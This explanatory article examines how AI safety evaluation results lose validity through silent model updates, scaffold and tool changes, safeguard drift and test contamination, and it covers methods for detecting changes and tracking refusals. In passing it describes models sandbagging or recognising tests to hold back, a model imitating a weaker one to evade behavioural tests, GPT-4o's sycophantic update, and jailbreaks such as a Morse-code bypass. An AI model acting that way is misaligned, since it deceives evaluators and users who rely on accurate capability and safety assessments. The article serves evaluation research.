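# How long AI safety evaluation results stay valid

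## What a safety evaluation result says, and how it can stop being true

An AI safety evaluation provides evidence about whether an AI system could cause serious harm. Testers may have the system try to break into a simulated computer network, or spend days looking for a wording that gets past its refusals. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government bodies run their own. The results inform decisions about release and protective measures. The public usually sees a number or a sentence in a report, and people may go on citing it long after the developer has replaced the tested version.

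Researchers have worked much more on producing safety evaluation results than on how long those results stay valid. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorts 262 papers on validating AI agents, meaning systems that act over many steps with tools and memory. The largest group, 105 papers, dealt mainly with evaluating behaviour, while only 14 papers dealt mainly with validity over time.

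In an invented example, testers give a model called Heron 20 simulated networks to break into and let it try each one ten times. It succeeds on 10 of the 200 attempts, or 5%. Its developer decided beforehand that a 20% success rate would count as dangerous, so the safety margin is 15 percentage points. The developer publishes the claim "Heron cannot reliably break into a network", defining "reliably" as a 20% success rate.

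### The parts of a deployed system

The core of an AI system is its weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and that determine how it turns input into output. The operator adds a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the user normally does not see. Tools let the model do more than write text, such as search the web or run code.

The scaffold is the software that ties these together, and it can be simple. In December 2024 US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two governments' AI safety institutes, tested OpenAI's o1 model with a program that ran in a loop. The program sent o1 a description of the task and the tools, read a command out of the reply, ran the command in a sealed-off virtual environment, added the output to a record of the exchange and sent the whole record back to o1. It repeated this until o1 solved the task or reached the message limit, which was 100 on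 one set of hacking challenges.

Safeguards are whatever the developer adds to stop harmful use. Some are outside the model, like a classifier that reads requests and blocks harmful ones. Others, like trained refusals, are in the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that safeguards are easier to remove once anyone can download the weights. One reason is that further training can undo trained refusals.

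What a safety evaluation result covers depends on how the thing tested is defined. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of evaluation, describes two natural definitions. If the thing tested is the bare model, a new prompt or tool is just more input, and only a change of weights makes a different model. If it is the deployed system, a change to the prompt template, the scaffold, the tools or even the procedure for picking each word makes a different system. Heron's developer switched from the second definition to the first. The testers measured Heron inside one scaffold with one set of tools, but the published sentence mentions only Heron.

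### Capability, safeguards and tendencies

Heron's 5% is a capability result, meaning that it concerns what the system can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The word "tried" matters because a capable system can still fail a test if a tool is broken, the instructions are unclear or it refuses the task. If 60 of Heron's 190 failures were refusals, the 5% partly measures Heron's safeguards.

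Testers who want to measure safeguards directly usually attack them and measure the effort needed to get past them. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. On one, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards. On the other, the attack took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. Both attacks succeeded, so the results show how much effort was needed at the time of the test. That effort can drop when someone publishes an easier method.

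Results about behavioural tendency, which researchers often call "propensity", concern what a system does when it could do otherwise. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) treats capability and propensity as the two separate objects of safety testing. A model can be capable of a behaviour without showing a tendency towards it. For example, UK AISI found that some models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test, when a prompt tells them to. It then searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for models reasoning openly about underperforming on their own initiative and found none, though it adds that its monitors might miss less overt sandbagging.

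### Why "can" lasts and "cannot" does not

If Heron breaks into a network once, then Heron, as configured that day, could break into that network, and nothing that happens later will undo it. "Heron cannot" has no such protection. It covers every prompt, tool and method that anyone might use, the testers tried a handful of them, and one success by anybody refutes it. (The weaker "cannot reliably" takes a run of successes, but it is exposed in the same way.)

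Long before language models, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed in *Structured programming* that testing can reveal bugs in a program but can never establish that it has none, because there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. He proposed proving programs correct from their text. No one has a comparable method for large AI models. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours.

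Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a system's success on a test sets a lower bound on its capabilities, but a failure sets no upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited everything the system can do. Similarly, testers' failure to get past a safeguard doesn't show that nobody can. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. Barnett and Thiergart consider a system's tendencies even harder to evaluate. Testers can catch a system misbehaving in a staged situation, but a system that behaves well there may simply have recognised the test.

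Mahran gives a reason that does not depend on the testers' effort. A system that draws finer distinctions than its evaluator can always answer as though it did not, but a system that draws coarser ones cannot fake the missing detail. So no purely behavioural test can expose a model that exactly imitates a weaker one. This theorem is about idealised agents, and it does not show that any existing model does this. It does mean that anyone who concludes from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability is assuming that the model cooperated with the test.

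This matters because inability claims were, according to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), the main support for developers' safety arguments up to that point. Barnett and Thiergart still see one way to defend such claims, at least where the concern is human misuse. Testers would have to find more of what a system can do than an attacker could, but not everything it could ever do. They might manage this if they can retrain the model and work without its safeguards, and if the attacker cannot steal the weights. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluations in 2024 met that standard.

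Even a 5% success rate can give an attacker a good chance of getting in after repeated tries. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance, an attacker would succeed at least once in ten tries with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and in 45 tries with probability of about 90%. Real attempts are rarely so independent. Heron's published 5% could reflect ten successes on one easy network or one success on each of ten networks. Ten tries per network would get it into 1 network out of 20 in the first case and 10 out of 20 in the second.

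### The disclaimer in the o1 report

The o1 test is also an early case of government testers stating these limits in their report. US AISI and UK AISI open with a disclaimer that they assessed a pre-deployment version of o1 and that an updated version might yield different findings. They describe the results as a partial assessment "at a particular point in time" and make no claims about how other versions perform.

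The institutes tested a version of o1 that lacked some of the safeguards planned for release. It also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, which the institutes worked around by adjusting prompts and adding simple error recovery. They thought a version better tuned for tool use might score higher, and they expected real users, with more time, to find techniques they had missed. o1 solved 35% of 40 public hacking challenges in a single attempt, on average, and 45% when it had ten attempts. The error bars around the report's scores account for the choice of tasks but not for how much the results would change with a different scaffold, so the true uncertainty is wider than the charts show.

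The disclaimer does not specify how large an update has to be before the findings lapse. It does keep the claims in the past tense and tied to a version, which many studies fail to do. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, contrasts a dated observation, that a named model scored 68% in a given month, with the sentence "Large language models achieve 68%", which turns the same finding into a claim about whatever models exist when someone reads it. Iacono examined 40 studies, and the newest model in each was typically 281 days old at publication. The studies were hand-picked and covered many subjects, so the figure may not apply to safety evaluations. Iacono's main point is that an old result remains evidence about the system tested, but readers can infer less from it as time passes. That point probably does apply to safety evaluations.

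### Five ways to lose a result

Suppose the developer of Heron trains new weights and serves them under the same name, perhaps as a silent update, a change that alters behaviour without public notice. The new version succeeds on 22% of attempts. The old result of 5% is still correct for the old version, but hardly anyone uses that version now. *Silent Updates* (2026) asks providers, among other questions, whether outsiders can match the model on offer to a published safety evaluation.

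A result can also stop being true when the model's weights stay the same but the conditions of its use change. A year after the test, someone releases a scaffold that keeps better notes over long tasks, or running costs fall and ordinary users can afford a larger inference budget (the tokens, turns or money allowed per attempt). Heron now succeeds 24% of the time.

A result can also change because the testers get better. A second team tests the same Heron weights in the same week as the first and notices that a formatting error was crashing many of the attempts. It adds a debugger and gets 26%, which changes what people know about Heron but nothing else.

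Tests can also become less reliable with age. After walkthroughs of the 20 break-ins appear online, Heron scores 60% with web search but does no better than before on an unfamiliar network. This is contamination, and here it makes the test overstate the risk. An ageing test can also understate it, if a model recognises the exercise and holds back.

Finally, the danger threshold can change. If the developer learns that attackers run hundreds of attempts in parallel and lowers the threshold from 20% to 4%, Heron's 5% result is still accurate but now exceeds the threshold. The threshold can also rise. Some developers judge a release by its marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Once a freely downloadable rival breaks into 30% of the networks, Heron's 5% adds almost nothing by that measure, although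 the world is no safer. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.

Reporting standards have begun to list such events. The template in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) has a place for triggers that should make people reconsider an evaluation. Its examples are shifts in performance, saturation, contamination and changes to the model or system. They don't include better testers or a revised danger level, which are the easiest to overlook because the system and the test look the same as before.

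### Became false, or false all along

The 24% and the 26% are each a worrying new number that followed a reassuring old one. Anyone could have obtained the 26% in the week of the test, but the scaffold behind the 24% did not exist yet. The inability argument in *Safety Cases* (2024) has a separate premise for each case. The first is that the testers' methods reliably drew out the system's abilities, and the second is that the system will stay incapable as it learns or is modified during deployment.

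Whether a result can stop being true again depends on where one draws the line around the system. If someone claims that "no tools or prompts will ever get these weights past 20%", any later success shows that the claim was false from the start, because the weights do not change. The claim "nobody can get past 20% with the tools now available" can be true in March and false in September, as better tools appear. An author who means the second claim but writes the first has probably published a false one.

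One case shows how to tell which has happened. In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests on which GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, averaged 0.05 out of 1 on exploiting buffer overflows, a common memory error. The model saw a source file and had to answer without reasoning or using tools. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, first reran the original prompt and got 0.02. They then let the model reason and gave it a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger. The score rose to 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten.

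The rerun is the instructive step. The old method still produced a low score, so the likely explanation for the jump is a better method and not a better model, and the original verdict was false on the day it appeared. The verdict had a second half, though. Meta's researchers had also judged that such models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence as they stood, and Glazunov and Brand did not overturn that: they thought the tools still needed substantial progress before they would matter to working security researchers. (The 0.05 was never quite a success rate, either. The test gives partial credit, and every solution that Glazunov and Brand obtained with the original prompt was a partial one.)

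If a claim has become false, a fresh test with the same method will catch it, so regular retesting is a reasonable defence. If the claim was false from the start, retesting with the same method repeats the error, and every other result that relies on that method is now in doubt, including results for the newest models. The claims about Heron divide as follows.

| What happened | "Heron cannot reliably break into a network" | What to do |
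|---|---|---|
| New weights under the old name | True of the old version, false of the new one | Test the new version |
| A new scaffold a year later | Became false of the systems people can build | Retest when tools or costs change |
| A second team with a better set-up | False from the start | Fix the method, then recheck other results that relied on it |
| Walkthroughs online | Still true, as far as anyone knows | Write new tasks |
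| A threshold of 4% | False by the new standard, though the measurement stands | Redo the comparison; the old data will do |

To sort a real case this way, someone usually has to rerun the old test on the old version. If the developer has withdrawn that version, or never gave it a name that identifies it exactly, nobody can rerun the test, and an outsider may never learn whether the model improved or the first testers missed something.

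## Check that the system in use is the one that was tested

A published result helps only readers who know which system it applies to. To check this, a reader has to identify the version the testers used and the version the provider now serves, then list the differences. The developer can do this from its own records, but outsiders depend on what the developer publishes. In 2026, most large providers publish too little for outsiders to identify even the version the testers used.

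### Find the version that the testers used

The name "Heron" could refer to a checkpoint, a snapshot or an alias. A checkpoint is a saved state of the weights, and training produces many of them. A snapshot is one fixed, dated version that users can call by name through the provider's API, the interface other programs use to send requests to a model. An alias is a name that stays the same while the provider changes the version behind it. If Heron's developer published the 5% result under an alias, readers cannot tell which version broke into the networks, and after the next update many will assume it was the new one.

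This happens with well-documented models too. OpenAI's forty-page system card for GPT-5, the safety document released with the model, reports scores for several variants on several categories of harmful request. It lists the tested systems as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Developers who use the API request dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and OpenAI does not specify which snapshot produced the scores.

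Sophia Abraham and Ben Bucknall work through this example in *Silent Updates*, their August 2026 study of what providers disclose about a model after its release. They scored nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, on 29 questions about version names, change logs, the retirement of old models and the link between safety tests and served versions. The average score was 16.4 out of a possible 37 points. They used four other questions to assess the documentation of seven hosts, such as AWS Bedrock and Together AI, that serve models from several developers.

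All nine developers put a date or version in at least some model names, and seven publish numerical safety results. Only Anthropic names a fixed snapshot as the thing it tested, and Abraham and Bucknall regard even that as partial. Anthropic states that it evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest score from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Using the highest score is cautious when claiming that a model can't do something, because it allows for variants stronger than the released one. But it is a poor baseline for detecting change, because a later snapshot could be more capable than the released one and still score below the old maximum.

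One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not rescore the companies, so another rater might change some borderline scores. The zeros are probably more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall looked for counterexamples to each. Another 2026 audit, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, covered seven developers and six hosts and also found none whose public documents fully connect a safety evaluation to the served system. Both audits used only public material, so they can't rule out that companies keep good private records.

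### Two checkpoints of one model

The exact checkpoint can matter a great deal, even within a few weeks. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gave results from two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

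Mythos Preview did not complete the other range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from that failure, because the model got stuck on the ordinary IT parts of the range. AISI did not report the number of attempts.

About a month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results from a newer checkpoint of the same model. The newer checkpoint completed the range "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before.

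A rise from 3 to 6 successes out of 10 is weak evidence by itself that the two checkpoints differ in capability. If they were equally capable and the nine successes fell at random among the twenty attempts, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37). To tell a true success rate of 30% from one of 60% with reasonable confidence, AISI would need between 40 and 50 attempts on each checkpoint.

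The "Cooling Tower" result is no stronger as a comparison of averages. If AISI also made ten attempts the first time, the difference between 0 and 3 completions has a p-value of about 0.21. But the three completions do refute the claim that Mythos Preview cannot complete Cooling Tower. The earlier April checkpoint may also have been able to complete it, since a model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 35% chance of failing ten in a row.

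AISI concludes that capability can jump without a new release, because later iterations of the same model can change AISI's estimates. This is probably right, since AISI also reports that the newer checkpoint was stronger on cyber tests generally, but the range results alone would not be enough to show it. Either way, a citation of "3 out of 10 for Mythos Preview" is incomplete unless it names the checkpoint.

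### Find the version now on offer

The second step is to look up which version the provider now serves under the same name. This is unusually easy for DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, whose *Change Log* records that it moved the alias deepseek-chat to a new version ten times between May 2024 and December 2025. The move in March 2025 raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 39.6 to 59.4. In April 2026 DeepSeek moved the alias again, to a version of V4-Flash, and set a date in July for discontinuing the alias.

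DeepSeek also changes the models behind its newer names. On 31 July 2026 it put a retrained model behind deepseek-v4-flash and reported a score of 76.7 on CyberGym, a security benchmark. On 10 September it began routing that name to V4.1 Flash, which scored 88.1. DeepSeek gives no test set-up for the September score, so part of the difference may come from the test. It also gave the new model its own name, deepseek-flash, and five weeks later it replaced the version behind that name too. The October entry in the change log lists scores on eleven benchmarks, none of them about security. A customer who chose deepseek-flash for its September security scores can't find matching figures in the change log for the version now in use.

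DeepSeek announced all of these updates. But a program that calls an alias keeps working after the switch, and its operator finds out only by reading the log. According to Abraham and Bucknall, two of the nine companies publish a central list of which snapshot each alias currently points to.

A date in a model's name doesn't guarantee that requests go to that version. In the thread *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?* on Google's developer forum, a customer asked whether the 05-06 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro still existed and was told that Google had redirected it to gemini-2.5-pro. Names without a date can be either fixed snapshots or aliases. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model. The provider's documentation is the only place to find out which kind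 a name is.

It is even harder to check which version of a model a chatbot is using. Seven of the nine companies in *Silent Updates* run both an API and a consumer chatbot, and none of the seven disclose which dated snapshot the chatbot uses. So results from testing the API may not apply to the model that the company's chatbot users get, even on the same day and under the same family name.

A model's host can complicate this check. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so the same GPT-5 model behaves differently in the two places. Hosts also sometimes offer a model after its developer has withdrawn it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, and AWS Bedrock listed it for another 143 days. A tester who needs to rerun an old test can therefore sometimes find the old weights on another host, though perhaps with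 different software around them.

Even when the two names match, the reader has to trust the provider, because the provider sets the model name returned with each API response. Abraham and Bucknall looked for a public way for an outsider to link a response to the evaluation of the system that produced it, and found none at any of the nine companies. They call the missing link a chain of custody, after the records that show who has handled a piece of evidence.

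Such a link is technically feasible. The host Replicate labels each deployed version with a content hash, a short code computed from the files, so any change to the files produces a different code. Old versions stay available, so a tester who records the hash can later rerun the test on the same version. Users still have to trust Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies, but they no longer have to guess which version a report was about. No other company or host in the study offers an equivalent.

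### List what changed

New weights need a new test, but many other parts of the system can change while the weights stay the same. Anthropic promises to keep the weights behind a model ID fixed, but reserves the right to update the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which determines how the system picks each word. It expects these updates to change behaviour only slightly, but most safeguard results depend on more than the weights.

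Hosts often store a model's weights with fewer bits per number, a technique called quantization, which makes the model cheaper to run but can also make it worse. Of the seven hosts in *Silent Updates*, only Together AI states the numerical precision it uses for each model. It runs OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b in a compact format called MXFP4, while Groq does not disclose the precision it uses for the same model.

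Routing can send requests for the same model name to different systems. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks. During that time, two customers using the same model ID could have received answers of different quality. The paper also mentions three incidents in 2025 in which Grok on X ran with a modified system prompt because of rogue employees or a bad update.

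Anthropic has published a detailed account of changes around fixed weights. In spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code, its programming agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three causes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to reduce waiting times. It reversed this on 7 April.
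- On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. It fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of answers, and removed it four days later.

Anthropic had tested the length limit for several weeks without seeing a decline. It found a 3% drop on one evaluation only later, when it removed lines of the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of tests. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, and finding its cause took more than a week. The API was unaffected.

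All three changes made the system less capable, so someone who used Claude Code in those weeks to test whether the model could carry out a long attack could have measured a forgetful version and underestimated it. Anthropic's repairs would then have raised the system's capability above the published figure, with no new model release to alert anyone to the change.

Providers can add tools in the same way. On 13 November 2026 DeepSeek added web search and page reading to its API for deepseek-flash. DeepSeek's servers handle the tool calls, and any customer can now give the model web access by setting a parameter, whether or not the safety testers gave it that access.

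Providers test their updates, but the tests sometimes miss what changed. OpenAI released GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to it within a year, all under the same name. An update released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about a day.

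OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good and that a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and decided to launch. Its early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial separately but had combined badly. One of them was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI did not proactively announce the update because it expected the difference to be subtle. It later committed to testing for sycophancy before deployment and announcing even subtle updates.

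A measurement of GPT-4o's sycophancy from early April 2025 would have been inaccurate for several days, after the model was changed, and accurate again once the change was reversed. A reader who knew only the model's name would have had no reason to suspect either change.

### Detect changes from outside

Even if the provider discloses nothing, an outsider can look for changes by sending the same requests repeatedly and comparing the answers. Until recently, doing this continuously for many models was too expensive. One volunteer project ran a set of standard questions on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

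A much cheaper method uses information that some APIs return along with the text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token it knows. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The figures fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, partly because servers process each request in a batch with other people's requests. So they take a group of readings from each of two periods, average the log probability of each token within each group, and compute

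S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two averages for token i and n is the number of tokens. To judge whether S is large, they pool all the readings, shuffle them into two random groups many times and count how often the random groups differ by more than the real ones did. If that seldom happens, something has probably changed.

In controlled trials, the method detected changes as small as one step of further training. Checking a model every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for an earlier statistical method and $332 for testing with a set of algebra questions.

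Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints (each one model at one provider) every hour for more than four months, with a deliberately high alarm threshold. They found 37 suspected changes, concentrated in 29 endpoints. The average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, but endpoints at the host Fireworks averaged 2.2 and the 19 at OpenAI had none. (The OpenAI observations total 6.9 years, which is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.4 a year.) If changes occurred at random across all endpoints at the average rate, an endpoint would have a 42% chance of going a year without one. All but three of the suspected changes affected models with openly available weights, where users might have expected more stability.

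Of the four providers the team contacted about suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new server software, and one of the 37 changes was probably a superficial one in how the provider decoded tokens. The method also needs an API that returns log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

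The 2026 paper removes that requirement. At a setting called temperature zero, a model picks its most probable token, so most prompts produce the same first token every time, even after a small change to the weights. But for a few prompts, two tokens are practically tied, and rounding and other small irregularities determine which one appears. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie. Chauvin and colleagues find these prompts by sending short random inputs three times each and keeping those that give more than one answer. They sample each one 50 times as a reference and later check whether both answers still appear.

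When two outputs are equally likely, three samples will all match by chance a quarter of the time. The team therefore combined up to five prompts per endpoint and counted a change only if the shift lasted at least four days. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, although the numbers are small and the endpoints differed from those in the earlier study. Together AI's change log confirms one of the eight changes. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion.

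These methods detect changes since monitoring began, but they cannot show that the model was the tested one to begin with. For models with open weights, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that compares the served model with an authentic copy on the tester's own computer. The test detected quantization, harmful further training, hidden jailbreak prompts and outright substitution better than earlier methods did with the same number of queries.

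For a closed model, safety testers could make this check partly possible by recording reference answers on the day of the test and publishing them with the result for later comparison. They would need to keep some prompts private, since a provider could learn to recognise the published ones. If they tested a pre-release version without safeguards, its answers may differ from the public version's from the start.

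An alarm is a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence that the safety result no longer holds, because one step of training can set it off without noticeably affecting dangerous capabilities. The absence of an alarm is also limited evidence that the result still holds. If a provider weakens a classifier that only acts on harmful requests, the reply to the letter "x" will stay the same.

Companies' terms of service may also be a legal obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine companies as restricting benchmarking in theirs. Only Cohere's terms prohibit it by name. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) have broader clauses about competing products that a company could plausibly apply to benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic used such a clause to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, and press reports named benchmarking among its concerns. An academic who sends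 one letter an hour is a less likely target, but a company could still enforce its terms against them.

### Systems that learn while in use

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes a system that keeps learning from its users, so its weights change even between releases. Its example is CodeBot, an invented programming assistant whose weights change a little whenever someone accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. After six months, nobody is using the version that the evaluators tested, even though nobody has released a new one.

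Learning that changes a model's weights differs from the memory features in current chatbots. When a chatbot recalls a user's name, software retrieves a stored note and adds it to the input, and the operator can delete the note. But if a harmful pattern has entered the weights, nobody knows how to remove it reliably. The weights that hold a model's skills also hold its safety training, so new learning can overwrite that training. CodeBot might learn exploitation techniques from legitimate security researchers, or gradually refuse less because users who argue with a refusal usually turn out to have a good reason.

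All three steps of the check then fail. The report still names the tested version, but the served version has no lasting name, and the list of differences grows with every conversation. A content hash would change at each update and a change detector would constantly raise alerts, which would be accurate but not useful. Repeatedly testing the live system could make the problem worse, because the model might learn from the tests and get better at passing them.

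The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests several partial remedies for systems that keep learning after they are tested, though none is fully developed. Examples include limiting how far a system may drift from its tested state before it must be tested again, and separating the parts that learn from the parts that carry safety behaviour. A drift limit needs a measure of distance that tracks danger. The size of the change in the weights may be a poor measure, since a small change could be more dangerous than a large one. According to the Initiative, frontier models did not yet learn this way at scale as of January 2026. If they start to, a developer could save a frozen copy at regular intervals, test it, and serve it until the next one passes. Each result would again apply to a specific version, but users would have to wait for the test before benefiting from what the system had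 learned.

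## Check that the safeguards still perform as reported

A model with fixed weights keeps any ability it has shown in a test, but its safeguards can get stronger or weaker within a week. Developers adjust their classifiers after release, sometimes to block more requests and sometimes fewer. Attackers also keep learning, so an unchanged safeguard tends to get easier to defeat. Safeguards can therefore be stronger or weaker than a published result indicates, and readers can't tell which from the result's age alone.

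How much it matters if safeguards weaken depends on what the model can do without them. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should report results both with and without safeguards. In their tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 each answered 70–75% of a set of questions on hazardous chemistry correctly. When the researchers turned the questions into openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. The two models had similar chemistry knowledge, so if o1's safeguards had weakened, it would have been about as dangerous as GPT-4o.

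### Repeat the same requests

The most direct check is to send a system the same requests again. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, does this with a test called BioTIER. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe its 542 prompts, which 15 specialists with PhDs wrote by hand and which had to pass three rounds of expert review. The prompts fall into three risk tiers:

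- **Catastrophe Avoidance** (249 prompts) covers a narrow set of the most dangerous topics, which models should refuse to discuss with general users.
- **Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern** (149 prompts) covers research that has legitimate uses but could also help an attacker. SecureBio thinks verified scientists should get answers and the general public should not.
- **Related Biology** (144 prompts) covers harmless biology, including general or widely known facts about risky subjects. Models should answer all of these.

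The refuse score is the percentage of the 398 dangerous and dual-use prompts that a system refuses, and the permit score is the percentage of the 144 harmless prompts that it answers. Readers need both, because a system that refused everything would have a perfect refuse score.

For the paper, the team sent each prompt ten times, without tools or follow-up questions. A request that the provider's API blocked counted as refused. Three small language models voted on whether each other reply contained the substance of what the user asked for. A partial answer with warnings counted as an answer, while general remarks on the subject counted as a refusal. The three judges agreed on about 96% of the replies they graded. They did not grade whether an answer was correct or useful to an attacker.

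Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models between April and June 2026. Refuse scores ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On 2 July they repeated the test on four leading models, with the same prompts and grading. SecureBio now repeats the test regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes two more large changes.

| System | Score | Earlier run | Later run | Change (points) |
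|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Refuse | 45.5% (11 May) | 73.5% (2 July) | +28.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Refuse | 67.2% (11 May) | 52.3% (2 July) | −14.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | Refuse | 80.2% (12 May) | 68.0% (2 July) | −12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Refuse | 94.9% (28 May) | 95.0% (2 July) | +0.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | Refuse | 88.5% (early October) | about 80% (early November) | about −8.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Permit | 37.3% (29 October) | 56.7% (5 November) | +19.4 |

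In the July rerun, the four models' permit scores moved by about 2 points at most. Claude Opus 5.5 showed the opposite pattern in the autumn, when it began answering many more harmless questions while its refuse score stayed near 99%.

It's hard to estimate a typical rate of change from these figures. Three of the four models in the July rerun changed substantially within about seven weeks, but four is a small sample, and the one that held steady had only five weeks to change. SecureBio singled out the two autumn cases because they had changed, and most of the other models it tracked that month were steady. Still, GPT-5.5's May score was off by 15 points by July.

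A fall in one system's refuse score also matters less if an equally capable system already answers the same questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 dangerous and dual-use prompts. BioTIER does not grade the quality of answers, so it can't show whether an attacker would gain anything by switching from DeepSeek-V3.1 to a stronger model with weakened safeguards.

### Separate real change from noise

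Language models choose their words partly at random, so a score will vary a little between runs even if nobody has changed the system. Suppose Heron's testers send it each of the 398 refuse prompts once. It refuses 318 of them in May (80%) and 306 in July (77%). The usual standard error of a percentage is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With n = 398, the standard error is 2.0 points for May and 2.1 for July. The standard error of the difference is √(2.0² + 2.1²), or 2.9 points. Heron's 3-point drop is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

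But both runs used the same prompts, and this calculation allows for the possibility that the July prompts happened to be harder. The testers can do better by comparing the two runs prompt by prompt. Most prompts will have had the same outcome both times, so the evidence of change is in those that flipped. Suppose 14 prompts went from refused to answered and 2 went from answered to refused. If nothing had changed, flips in both directions would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 0.4% of the time (using the exact form of McNemar's test), so Heron has almost certainly changed.

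If instead 46 prompts flipped one way and 34 the other, the scores would still be 80% and 77%. A split at least that uneven happens by chance about 22% of the time, so the testers would have little reason to think that Heron had changed. They can tell these cases apart only if they kept the result for each prompt.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired comparisons of this kind whenever practical, because even unrelated models tend to do well or badly on the same questions. Two runs of the same system should agree even more closely, so pairing should help more.

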